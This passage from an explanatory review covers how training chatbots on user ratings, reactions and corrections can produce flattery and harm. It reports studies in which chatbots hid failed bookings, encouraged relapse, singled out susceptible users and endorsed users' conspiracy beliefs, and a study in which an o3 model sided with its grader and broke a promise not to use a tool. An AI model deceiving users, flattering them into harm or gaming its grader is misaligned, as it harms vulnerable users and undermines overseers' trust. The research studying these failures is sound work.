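The harmful behaviour often carried over from the training situations to other settings, so the tests probably missed it because they contained nothing to trigger it. They consisted of quiz questions that included the user's guess, requests for feedback on poems and arguments, and unfinished sentences that could be completed offensively. None involved a user seeking permission to start drinking again, and a warm message that encourages a relapse contains no toxic language to detect.

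Adding safety data to the training made the harm harder to detect. The researchers mixed in standard collections of safe and unsafe replies, up to 75% of the data in each round, and the therapy chatbot remained almost as harmful as before. But its test scores improved, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the safety data was working.

Filtering out harmful conversations before training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, worked better. It often reduced the harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The judge had access to the failed booking, and its instructions defined hiding an error as deception, but it still failed to remove many of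 these conversations.

The filter also failed in therapy talk and politics, but in a different way. The conversations it let through were mostly harmless or borderline, yet the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from them. Even after a filter removes the worst examples, training will keep pushing the chatbot towards encouragement if the most encouraging replies still get the highest ratings.

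### How much the simulation can show

Some of the feedback rules are unrealistic. A booking tool that always fails would not last long, and risky acts don't reliably lead to a good experience. Williams and colleagues concede this but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it does. They also argue that the 2% result makes the realism of the average user less important, because a small minority who reward harmful replies may be enough to produce it. Repeating the training with real people would be expensive and, in these settings, hard to justify ethically.

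The reply is convincing for bookings but less so for risky advice. The researchers ran the 2% test only in therapy conversations, so extending it to people who happen to enjoy a risky act is a guess. The therapy result also depends on the simulation's assumption that susceptible people consistently reward encouragement. The experiment shows what training does if that assumption is true, but it doesn't test whether real users behave that way.

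### Approval in real conversations

The best evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research, looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. A language model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe", so the researchers did not have to read users' messages.

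Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software.

For approval, the team used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. It compared the share of thumbs-up in conversations with a moderate or severe risk with the share in all of them:

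| Risk | Severe cases in ordinary use | Approval where the risk was present | Approval where the harm seemed to have happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False beliefs | 0.076% | Above average | Above average |
| Borrowed moral judgments | 0.01% to 0.1% | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions at odds with the user's values | 0.01% to 0.1% | Above average | Well below average |

Real users thus gave more approval to conversations that put them at risk. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate more generously when they talk about relationships. It may still reflect who the users were. Someone who lets Claude make decisions for them probably likes Claude already, and might have approved of a more careful reply just as readily. Sharma and colleagues couldn't compare different replies to the same message, so their result supports the simulation's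 assumption but doesn't prove it.

The reversal in the last column for moral judgments and actions is weak evidence that a typical user would withdraw their approval after acting on bad advice and learning the consequences, because the classifier often recognised these cases from expressions of regret. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". People who write that will naturally press thumbs-down. Those who regretted the message a week later and never returned don't appear in the column.

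Approval stayed above average in conversations where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. In the worst cases, Claude agreed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against the user, with language such as "CONFIRMED". Most people who took up such beliefs showed no regret. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him has good reason to approve of a chatbot that agreed with him, so his rating can't correct the error.

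The team tested only indirectly whether training on these thumbs ratings would make Claude worse. It wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out harmful replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best answer to each. This reward model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, not just popular ones. Selecting more strongly with it barely changed the share of harmful replies. The broader training seems to have removed most of the bias in users' approval, but it did not teach the reward model to prefer the safer reply.

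The severe cases are also far rarer than 2%. If rated conversations resembled ordinary use, about 760 in a million would carry a severe risk of false beliefs. The number may be higher because users choose which conversations to rate. Nobody has shown that an agent can learn through training to target so few people, although Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened as they reduced the share to 2%.

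### Liking, wanting and well-being

People can want more of something even as they like it less, as with a phone game, and neither wanting nor liking it shows that it is good for them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured wanting, liking and benefit separately in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

The researchers made Llama 3.1 70B more or less relationship-seeking by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. At the most relationship-seeking end, it joked, described feelings, claimed experiences of its own and expressed personal interest in the user. At the other end, it was formal and distant. In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five strengths of this pattern, and the participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.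 The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
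| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because people warmed to the formal versions. A developer who trains on ratings from new users would therefore overestimate how much people will value a chatbot's friendliness a month later. Switching from ratings to return visits might not solve this, because people still wanted more companionship after their enjoyment had declined. However, Kirk and colleagues measured that desire by asking people, not by seeing whether they came back.

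Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month in every group, and rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so sadness might have risen more slowly in a longer trial. When the researchers let participants choose whether to spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, 44% did, but the rate wasn't significantly higher overall for the relationship-seeking versions.

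Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning their wanting rose while their liking fell. Chance alone could produce a similar figure, because each person's two trends could go up or down, and random directions would put about a quarter of participants in each of the four combinations. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more showed the pattern. The difference was one more in every 11 when people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version were compared with those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

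The results for health are fairly precise, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way for emotional health. A month with a friendlier chatbot therefore made very little difference to participants' health on average. But this average, like an average rating, can hide harm to a small group. If 2% of participants had become worse by a full standard deviation, the mean would have fallen by only 0.02 standard deviations.

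Conversations about personal problems are clearer evidence that ratings can mislead. People who talked with the chatbot about their own lives initially liked it more than people who talked with it about politics. After a month, their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than the politics group's. It was no worse than the emotional health of people who had used the chatbot only once, so they had probably missed a small benefit rather than suffered harm. However, the one-time users were in a separate study, and the researchers did not assign people at random between the two studies.

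In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic chatbot gave it higher ratings throughout, but they came to find talking to other people more effortful and less satisfying. The researchers had built the conversations around doubtful plans, such as ending a friendship or going without sleep, so the effect may be smaller when people ask for more ordinary advice.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial among people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Participants randomly assigned to stop using AI assistants became less lonely and had more contact with others. They knew which group they were in, and giving up an assistant also frees time, so the result doesn't show that anything in ChatGPT's training made them lonely.

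Wanting more of something isn't always a sign of harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### Pleasing habits or the aim of pleasing

Training on approval could produce a chatbot that flatters out of habit or one that aims to please. The habitual flatterer might praise every poem because praise has received high ratings, while the other would work out what its current grader wants and supply that. They could look identical during training, but a sycophancy test that rewards candour might separate them. The habitual flatterer would fail, while the chatbot that aims to please might recognise the test, answer candidly, and then go back to flattering users.

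Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure the second tendency, which they call reward-seeking. They work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and at OpenAI. Telling a model in its prompt what the grader wants would be a poor test, since the model might not believe it. So the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, manuals and memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code while users prefer double ones, and the other copy learned the reverse. They then calculated

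$$\text{gap} = P(\text{single} \mid \text{grader: single, users: double}) - P(\text{single} \mid \text{grader: double, users: single})$$

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap. A model that writes single quotation marks out of habit uses them equally often in both cases, so its gap is about zero.

The team applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, both against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Their preferences between users and leadership changed much less. This is evidence against the idea that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

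The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a higher-stakes test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The 87% was close to the late version's usual rate, so the documents changed its behaviour mainly by making it more honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

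This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. When users are the graders, what they will approve of can conflict with what is good for them. The experiments did not test this conflict, because their graders were automated and did not represent users' approval.

The results of Williams and colleagues fit learned habits somewhat better than a hidden aim of winning approval. When they let a trained chatbot reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user and did not mention approval. It had not reasoned before replying during training, so training had apparently changed its justifications as well as its advice. But written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a reply, so a hidden aim remains possible.

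Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but reason about the grader in tasks that resemble its training. In the online discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader asked whether the method could measure sycophancy. The reply was that it could, but the team had done little to explore such uses.

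## Other signals taken from users' reactions and corrections

Users reveal more in their messages than in a star rating, because they laugh, complain, rephrase questions and correct mistakes. Several teams have trained chatbots on these reactions, partly because users don't have to press a button to provide them.

### Laughter, sentiment and length

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 small chatbots and turned the users' reactions into rewards. A program that predicts emojis scored how positive each message sounded. Other rewards were based on how often the user wrote "ha", the number of words in the user's reply and the length of the conversation. The chatbot also earned rewards for asking questions and for staying close in meaning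 to what the user had written. The full reward combined these with roughly equal weights.

Using conversation length as a reward raised the credit-assignment problem again. In a conversation of $N$ messages, the team gave message $n$ a reward of $\gamma^{N-n}N$. They trained with a discount of $\gamma = 0.5$, so the ninth of ten messages earns 5 and the first about 0.02. Most of the credit for a long conversation therefore goes to the messages just before the user left, which would count as failures under Chai's rule.

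The team trained the chatbot with Q-learning, choosing each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. Learning only from recorded conversations is risky, because the policy favours replies with high estimated value, and some of those estimates are high by mistake. A live user would soon expose the mistake, but a recording can't. Jaques and colleagues therefore used the kind of penalty that Lambert describes, which keeps the new policy close to the starting model. Training maximised

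$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(\tau)]}{c} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau)]$$

where $\tau$ is a sequence of words, $r$ is the reward, $q$ gives the new policy's probabilities, $p$ gives the starting model's, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single word $a$ after the text $s$, it amounts to

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The team set $c$ to 2. If training raises a word's probability from 10% to 40%, the penalty is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, so the word must add about 2.8 points of reward to offset it.

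Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and made every reply as long as the system allowed, using phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more polite, cheerful and supportive.

### Which reactions made a better chatbot

To compare the rewards, the team trained a separate version on each one and paid crowdworkers to talk to them. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with about 45,000 exchanges and a simpler starting model. The crowdworkers rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7 each, so the totals below can range from 5 to 35.

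| What training rewarded | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (starting model) | 18.6 | 16.0 |
| Positive sentiment from the user | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Questions from the chatbot | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| Longer messages from the user | 13.7 | – |
| Longer conversations | 13.6 | – |
| Users' votes on single replies | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| Laughter from the user | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| Less repetition by the chatbot | – | 15.5 |
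| Positive sentiment from the chatbot | – | 12.1 |

No trained version scored higher than the model it started from, and in the first study even the best one was clearly worse. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the 2020 versions were trained on too little data and converged on a narrow range of replies, which would explain why they repeated themselves more.

The researchers conclude that users' reactions make better rewards than their votes, which were rare. The evidence is thin, because each total has a margin of error of about 2 points. In 2019 the version trained on user sentiment beat the one trained on votes by 2.4 points, but it was also the best of eight versions, so some of its lead may be luck. In 2020 the two scored almost the same.

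Of the eight versions in the 2020 comparison, the one trained to sound positive (last row) drew the most favourable reactions from users but got the lowest ratings. A developer who chose a version by counting favourable reactions would therefore have picked the lowest-rated one. People may answer a friendly message in a friendly way even when they think the conversation is poor.

A reward for positive sentiment should discourage provocation, as selecting for joyful answers did with BlenderBot, but it also encourages flattery. Jaques and colleagues counted phrases such as "you're right" and "that's a good idea" as supportive, even if the user was wrong or the idea was bad. The conversation-length reward encourages the agent to prolong conversations. In 2020 the team found that length was not higher for replies that users had voted up, and left it out of the combined reward.

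### Learning from players' own lines

A chatbot can also learn by imitating its users, which requires no reward. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Dialogue in the Wild*, using a fantasy game on Facebook Messenger. A player and a chatbot each took a character, such as a thief or a queen, and exchanged six messages apiece. The player then chose whether to play another round. More than 13,000 people played, and the team used the players' 231,000 messages as examples of what a character should say next.

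The team retrained the chatbot twice as messages came in. At the start, it could pick a player's real next line out of 20 options 81.6% of the time, and after the second retraining it could do so 87.6% of the time. Each message cost about a fifth as much as one from a crowdworker, because the team paid only for advertisements.

Players noticed less of a difference. They continued to another round after 68% to 75% of rounds, depending on the version. Adding players' messages to the training data raised this rate by 1.3 percentage points (±0.7), while using a model seven times larger lowered it by 3.2 points. In a follow-up test, crowdworkers found that the larger model made fewer mistakes about its character and location, but they marked 5.3% of its messages as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% of the smaller model's.

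Imitation does not reward a reply for pleasing the player, so it does not particularly encourage flattery. But the chatbot does pick up the players' habits. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers playing the same game, "kiss" 6.1 times as often and "goonbye" 4 times as often. This is harmless in a fantasy game, but a companion app that imitated its users could learn both hostility and romance from them. Choosing between versions by how many players continue could also bring back the tendency to prolong conversations, although the six-message limit prevented a character from dragging out a single round.

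### Handling users in bad faith

The same approach failed on an open website. When Xu and colleagues trained a small version of BlenderBot 3 to imitate its users, the share of its replies that their reward model classified as good fell from 83% to 79%. Crowdworkers had rated only 66% of the users' messages as good, and only 46% of those in adversarial conversations. The game had awarded points for staying in character, which probably encouraged better writing.

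The team relied instead on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Users who pressed thumbs-down could choose a reason, and crowdworkers later judged samples of the same replies:

| User's feedback on the reply | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
| --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 45.8% |
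| Thumbs-down: off topic | 38.4% |

A thumbs-up barely distinguished a reply from an unrated one, while an "off topic" label was a strong sign of a problem. But crowdworkers thought about half of the replies marked nonsensical were fine.

To remove bad-faith votes, Xu and colleagues trained a model on some of the votes and had it predict the rest. They then dropped all votes from users who disagreed with the predictions too often. This raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker judgments reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered votes raised that to only 89.2%. When choosing examples of good replies for the final chatbot, the team also left out examples from users whose conversations contained unsafe messages.

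After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the new chatbot's replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Live users gave a thumbs-up to 3.5% of its replies, up from 2.1%, and a thumbs-down to 1.4%, down from 1.6%. Much of this improvement came from training the reward model on the crowdworkers' judgments.

The filter protects against trolls, which closes off one way the chatbot could learn to be provocative, but it may make flattery worse. If most users like compliments, the few who vote them down will look unreliable, and the filter could remove those voters. Training on the reward model's outputs alone did not make the chatbot safer. In the most hostile test conversations, the small version gave safe replies 64.2% of the time before this training and 59.8% after. The figure rose above 99% only after the team added examples of changing the subject when a conversation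 became unsafe.

### The train, not the flight

Written corrections can be more specific than a thumbs-down with a reason. Suppose Carla asks a chatbot when she will reach Barcelona if she leaves Madrid at nine, and it replies, "The flight lands at 10:20." She could write back that she meant the train.

In the first version of this story, she leaves and gives the conversation two stars. If the conversation had four replies and the average rating is 3, splitting the credit equally gives each reply (2 − 3)/4 = −0.25. Training then makes all four replies slightly less likely, including a good restaurant tip, because the rating contains no information about the flight.

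In the second version, she writes, "no, I meant the train, not the flight". The developer now knows which reply failed and why, and can have a language model write a better one. Training can then directly favour the new reply over the old one.

The correction can even show which words were wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and recalculate the probability of each word in its original reply. The training signal for word $y_i$ is

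$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation before the reply, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ are the earlier words of the reply. For Carla's conversation, the values might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

| Word | Probability before her correction | Probability after it | Signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
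| "flight" | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.0 |
| "at" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Training makes "flight" less likely and leaves the other two words alone.

By contrast, a continuation label that required only one more message would count the failed reply as a success. A press of Chai's retry button would mark it as a failure but not record why. Training on corrections should discourage the chatbot from provoking users, because a complaint counts against the reply that caused it. It also gives the chatbot no credit for delaying a goodbye.

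A correction is more informative than a star rating when the user is the best authority on the point. Users know what they meant, whether a reply was too long, and whether the code ran on their computer, but they can be wrong about history or medicine. If a user rejects a correct date and the model changes its answer, the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues would make the correct date less likely next time. Repeated challenges can make a chatbot abandon a right answer, as in Naveed and Fain's tests. Training on corrections could therefore teach a chatbot to agree with users even before they object.

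Even Carla's message doesn't fully show what the chatbot should learn, because her question was ambiguous. If the chatbot learns to assume that users mean the train, it will give the wrong answer to the next person who means the flight. It may be better for it to learn to ask which one they mean.

### Training on corrections

Users often correct dialogue agents. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the reply, and 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, refinements and feedback made up 83% of users' messages.

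Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the unsatisfactory replies in light of what the user wrote next, and was then trained to prefer the rewrites. OpenAI's o3 compared replies from the untrained and trained models with ChatGPT's original replies, each time choosing the one the user would probably prefer. The untrained Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons and the trained one 52.0%. In a separate test, ten people preferred the trained model's replies to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time.

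The users' feedback explains only part of the gain. When the model rewrote replies without seeing the failed version or the user's message, training on the rewrites still raised the win rate to 46.3%. Rewriting alone therefore accounted for about 14 of the 19.5 points gained, and the feedback added about 6.

Filtering mattered even more. Jin and colleagues discarded a rewrite if a reward model scored it below the original, and they also removed low-quality examples. This filtering raised the gains from 2.5 to 23.4 points on tests based on users' conversations and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard tests. The method therefore learns mostly from user feedback that is consistent with the reward model's scores, so any bias toward flattery in those scores will carry over.

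Kleine Buening and colleagues needed less filtering. They trained Qwen3 8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for containing feedback, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With the same number of conversations chosen at random, the win rate rose to 50.7%, but a score for hard maths and coding requests fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The method can use random conversations partly because an unrelated message, such as a maths question from a user who had just asked for an email, hardly changes the probabilities. But Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer the chatbot towards harmful replies.

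### A noisy teacher

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got less encouraging results. They took WildChat requests where the user had complained about the reply and had GPT-4o mini answer them again, either from the request alone or after also reading the failed reply and the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, to imitate the new answers.

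| Model and test | Trained on answers written without the complaint | Trained on answers written with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna, short questions (MT-Bench) | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, short questions (MT-Bench) | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, complex requests (WildBench) | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, complex requests (WildBench) | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training on the complaints helped with short questions but did considerable harm with complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that complex requests usually spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. Teaching a chatbot that Carla's question meant the train creates this problem. Jin and colleagues may have avoided much of the problem by discarding rewrites that scored below the original.

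Praise was a worse training signal than complaints. In LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena, Liu and colleagues found that many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to make the chatbot break its rules, and users encouraged it when it complied. A chatbot trained on such praise could learn to help with harmful requests, which is a separate problem from flattery. Complaints seldom had this problem, because less than 3% of the replies users complained about were refusals.

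Recognising feedback is also difficult. When GPT-4o mini had to label every user message in a conversation as praise, complaint or neither, its labels matched the researchers' only 55% of the time. The percentages that Jin and colleagues obtained with the larger GPT-4o are therefore probably rough.

### Rewards that depend on the user's history

One correction may reveal little about what a person generally wants. *UPSHIFT* (2026) lists several reasons: the chatbot may misunderstand the feedback, the next message may move the task forward instead of revising the reply, and the user's goals may change. *UPSHIFT* hypothesizes that combining many messages from the same user reveals a stable preference. If Carla changes the chatbot's suggested flight to a train on five trips, the chatbot can reasonably assume she wants a train on the sixth, but not that everyone does.

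Jin and colleagues used a language model to summarise each user's past conversations in a short description, or "persona", which they gave to a reward model. For each request, Llama generated 64 candidate replies, and the reward model used the persona to pick the best and worst as a training pair. This method works even when the user never comments on the reply.

Training with personas is appealing because users want different things. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% appeared from the summaries to prefer full answers and 36% short ones, so a single reward for everyone would probably disappoint the second group. o3 judged that the version trained with personas suited the user better than ChatGPT's original reply in 61.0% of cases, compared with 52.7% for a version trained on the same requests with a generic reward. The gap in overall preference was smaller, 51.3% against 47.9%. o3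 based its judgments on its own summary of the user's history, so the test partly measures whether two language models interpret that history in the same way.

A model can also adapt to one person without a written summary. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on messages from a simulated user who liked short, casual replies. A second language model played the user and also judged the replies. After 50 exchanges, it preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the trained model soon adapted. But real people state their preferences less consistently than the simulated user did.

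Of the approaches in this section, rewards based on a user's history carry the greatest risk of flattery. Recording in a persona that a user likes short answers is harmless, but recording that he likes support for his plan to leave his job could teach the chatbot to encourage him, whatever the plan's merits. Personas also provide the kind of cue that the chatbots studied by Williams and colleagues used to single out susceptible users. A developer could limit personas to details such as answer length, format and level of expertise, and leave out beliefs, habits and personal troubles. Jin and colleagues tested how well their models followed instructions and suited each user, but not whether the models had become more sycophantic.

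## Objectives that do not rest on the user's immediate approval

A user's correction gives more information than a star rating, but it comes from the same person at the same moment. Someone who has just read a reply may like a wrong answer or resent good advice. A developer can avoid relying on that immediate reaction by asking someone else to judge the reply, or by waiting to see what it led to.

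### Raters who score named qualities

In 2020 Google's researchers tested a chatbot called Meena by asking crowdworkers whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the other person had said. If someone writes "I love tennis", the answer "That's nice" makes sense but would fit almost any remark, while a comment about a favourite player is both sensible and specific. Averaged across the two questions, Meena's replies passed 79% of the time and human speakers' 86%. Asking about specificity guards against the blandness that MILABOT learned from star ratings, since "I don't know" is a sensible answer to almost any question.

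Google used these scores only to evaluate Meena, but it also trained its next chatbot, LaMDA (described in 2022), on them. Crowdworkers labelled whether replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and LaMDA learned to predict these labels for its own candidate replies. It discarded candidates with a low predicted safety score, then ranked the rest by a sum in which sensibleness counted three times as much as either specificity or interest.

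A rater has no reason to be pleased by a compliment to someone else, so under these scores a chatbot gains little from flattering the user and nothing from keeping the user talking. But the scores don't measure whether advice is good. When Williams and colleagues' chatbot described taking medication from work as "a temporary loan", the reply made sense in context and was highly specific, so raters could have penalized it only through the safety label.

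Outside raters are also poor at judging how users felt, as they were in the Alexa Prize. A developer who relies only on their ratings may build a chatbot that users find dull, even if the raters like it.

### Weighted sums and constraints

Many developers keep users' approval and combine it with other rewards, as Meta did when it gave predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 beside helpfulness and safety. The way they combine the rewards can matter as much as the weights. Suppose Tom has a verbal job offer and asks whether he should resign today. The chatbot drafts three replies (the scores are invented):

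| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted approval | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for a signed contract, because verbal offers fall through | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| Congratulations! Get the contract signed, then tell your boss | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.700 |
| Congratulations! Go and tell your boss today | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.725 |

Write $h$ for helpfulness, $a$ for approval and $w$ for the weight on approval. A weighted sum picks the reply with the highest value of

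$$(1-w)\,h + w\,a$$

With equal weights, that is the advice to resign today. A constraint instead sets a minimum for helpfulness and picks the best-liked reply that meets it:

$$\text{maximise } a \quad \text{subject to } h \ge c$$

With $c = 0.75$, the third reply drops out and Tom gets the second, which contains the sound advice and the congratulations.

In a weighted sum, a high enough approval score can outweigh bad advice. In Tom's conversation, that happens once the weight on approval passes about 0.46. A weight of 0.3 would also have selected the second reply, but the developer has to choose one weight for all conversations, and in some of them the bad reply will get far more approval than it does in Tom's.

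One weakness of constraints is that they don't reward a reply for exceeding the minimum, so a reply that scores 0.76 for helpfulness beats one that scores 0.95 if users like it slightly more. The method also depends on accurate helpfulness scores. If the reward model scores enthusiasm as help and gives the third reply 0.78, that reply passes the minimum and Tom resigns today. Training tends to exploit such errors, because the replies that wrongly pass are often the ones users like.

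A subtler problem arises when the constraint applies to the average reply instead of each one. In reinforcement learning, developers often enforce it with a penalty that grows until the average is high enough:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}[a] + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[h] - c\right)$$

Suppose 98% of users get replies that average 0.80 for helpfulness and the other 2%, the gamblers from earlier, get replies that score 0. The overall average is 0.784, so a constraint that sets the minimum average at 0.75 allows the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Han and colleagues' suggestion of counting hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high avoids this, because the threshold applies to each reply.

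### Ratings after the outcome is known

Users can judge advice better after they have seen its results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to chatbots that give advice. In its main setting, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the features of the three products available. The shopper asks about them, buys one or none, and then rates the chatbot.

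An immediate rating depends on what the shopper believes. In simplified notation, the two kinds of rating estimate

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\,[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\,[U(s,z)]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, including whether the television has 8K resolution, $z$ is the shopper's state of mind after the chat, and $U$ is how well things turn out for them. For the immediate rating, $s$ comes from the shopper's beliefs, $b(z)$, which the chatbot has just influenced, while for the hindsight rating it comes from $W$, a separate account of what happened. A false claim about the resolution raises the immediate rating but doesn't change the television's actual resolution.

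Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones is hard to justify, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. Llama 3.1 70B played the shopper, worked out how the purchase would turn out, and judged the chatbot with that knowledge. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 of these judgments for each of three settings: shopping, restaurants and university courses. They trained other copies on immediate judgments.

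The team scored utility as 0 for a shopper who bought nothing and −1 for one who bought an unsuitable product. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8. Training on immediate judgments steadily raised satisfaction but lowered utility, which fell below zero in the shopping setting. Training on hindsight raised both. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate judgments claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight correctly told the shopper that none did.

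The team then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other:

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning how the purchase turned out (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing, yet they rated it about as highly as other users rated theirs. If the first chatbot's 0.05-star lead is real, an A/B test on immediate ratings would need about 6,200 ratings per version to detect it, and would then favour the worse chatbot.

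Immediate ratings were correlated with utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. This result suggests that the link can weaken once a chatbot learns to raise its ratings. A developer who checks that ratings track real benefit before training would therefore have to check again afterward.

The shopping task suits the method unusually well. The researchers told participants what they needed, and a single fact settled whether the purchase met that need. No single fact settles whether advice about a marriage is good, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated chains of events will need more than their simple simulation. They also point out that the simulator's errors don't reward the chatbot for misleading anyone, because the chatbot's words don't affect those errors. But a simulator that wrongly predicts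 a good outcome from a relapse would still reward the chatbot for encouraging one.

Training on hindsight reduced sycophancy only slightly. On a standard sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate judgments 70.0% and the version trained on hindsight 66.7%.

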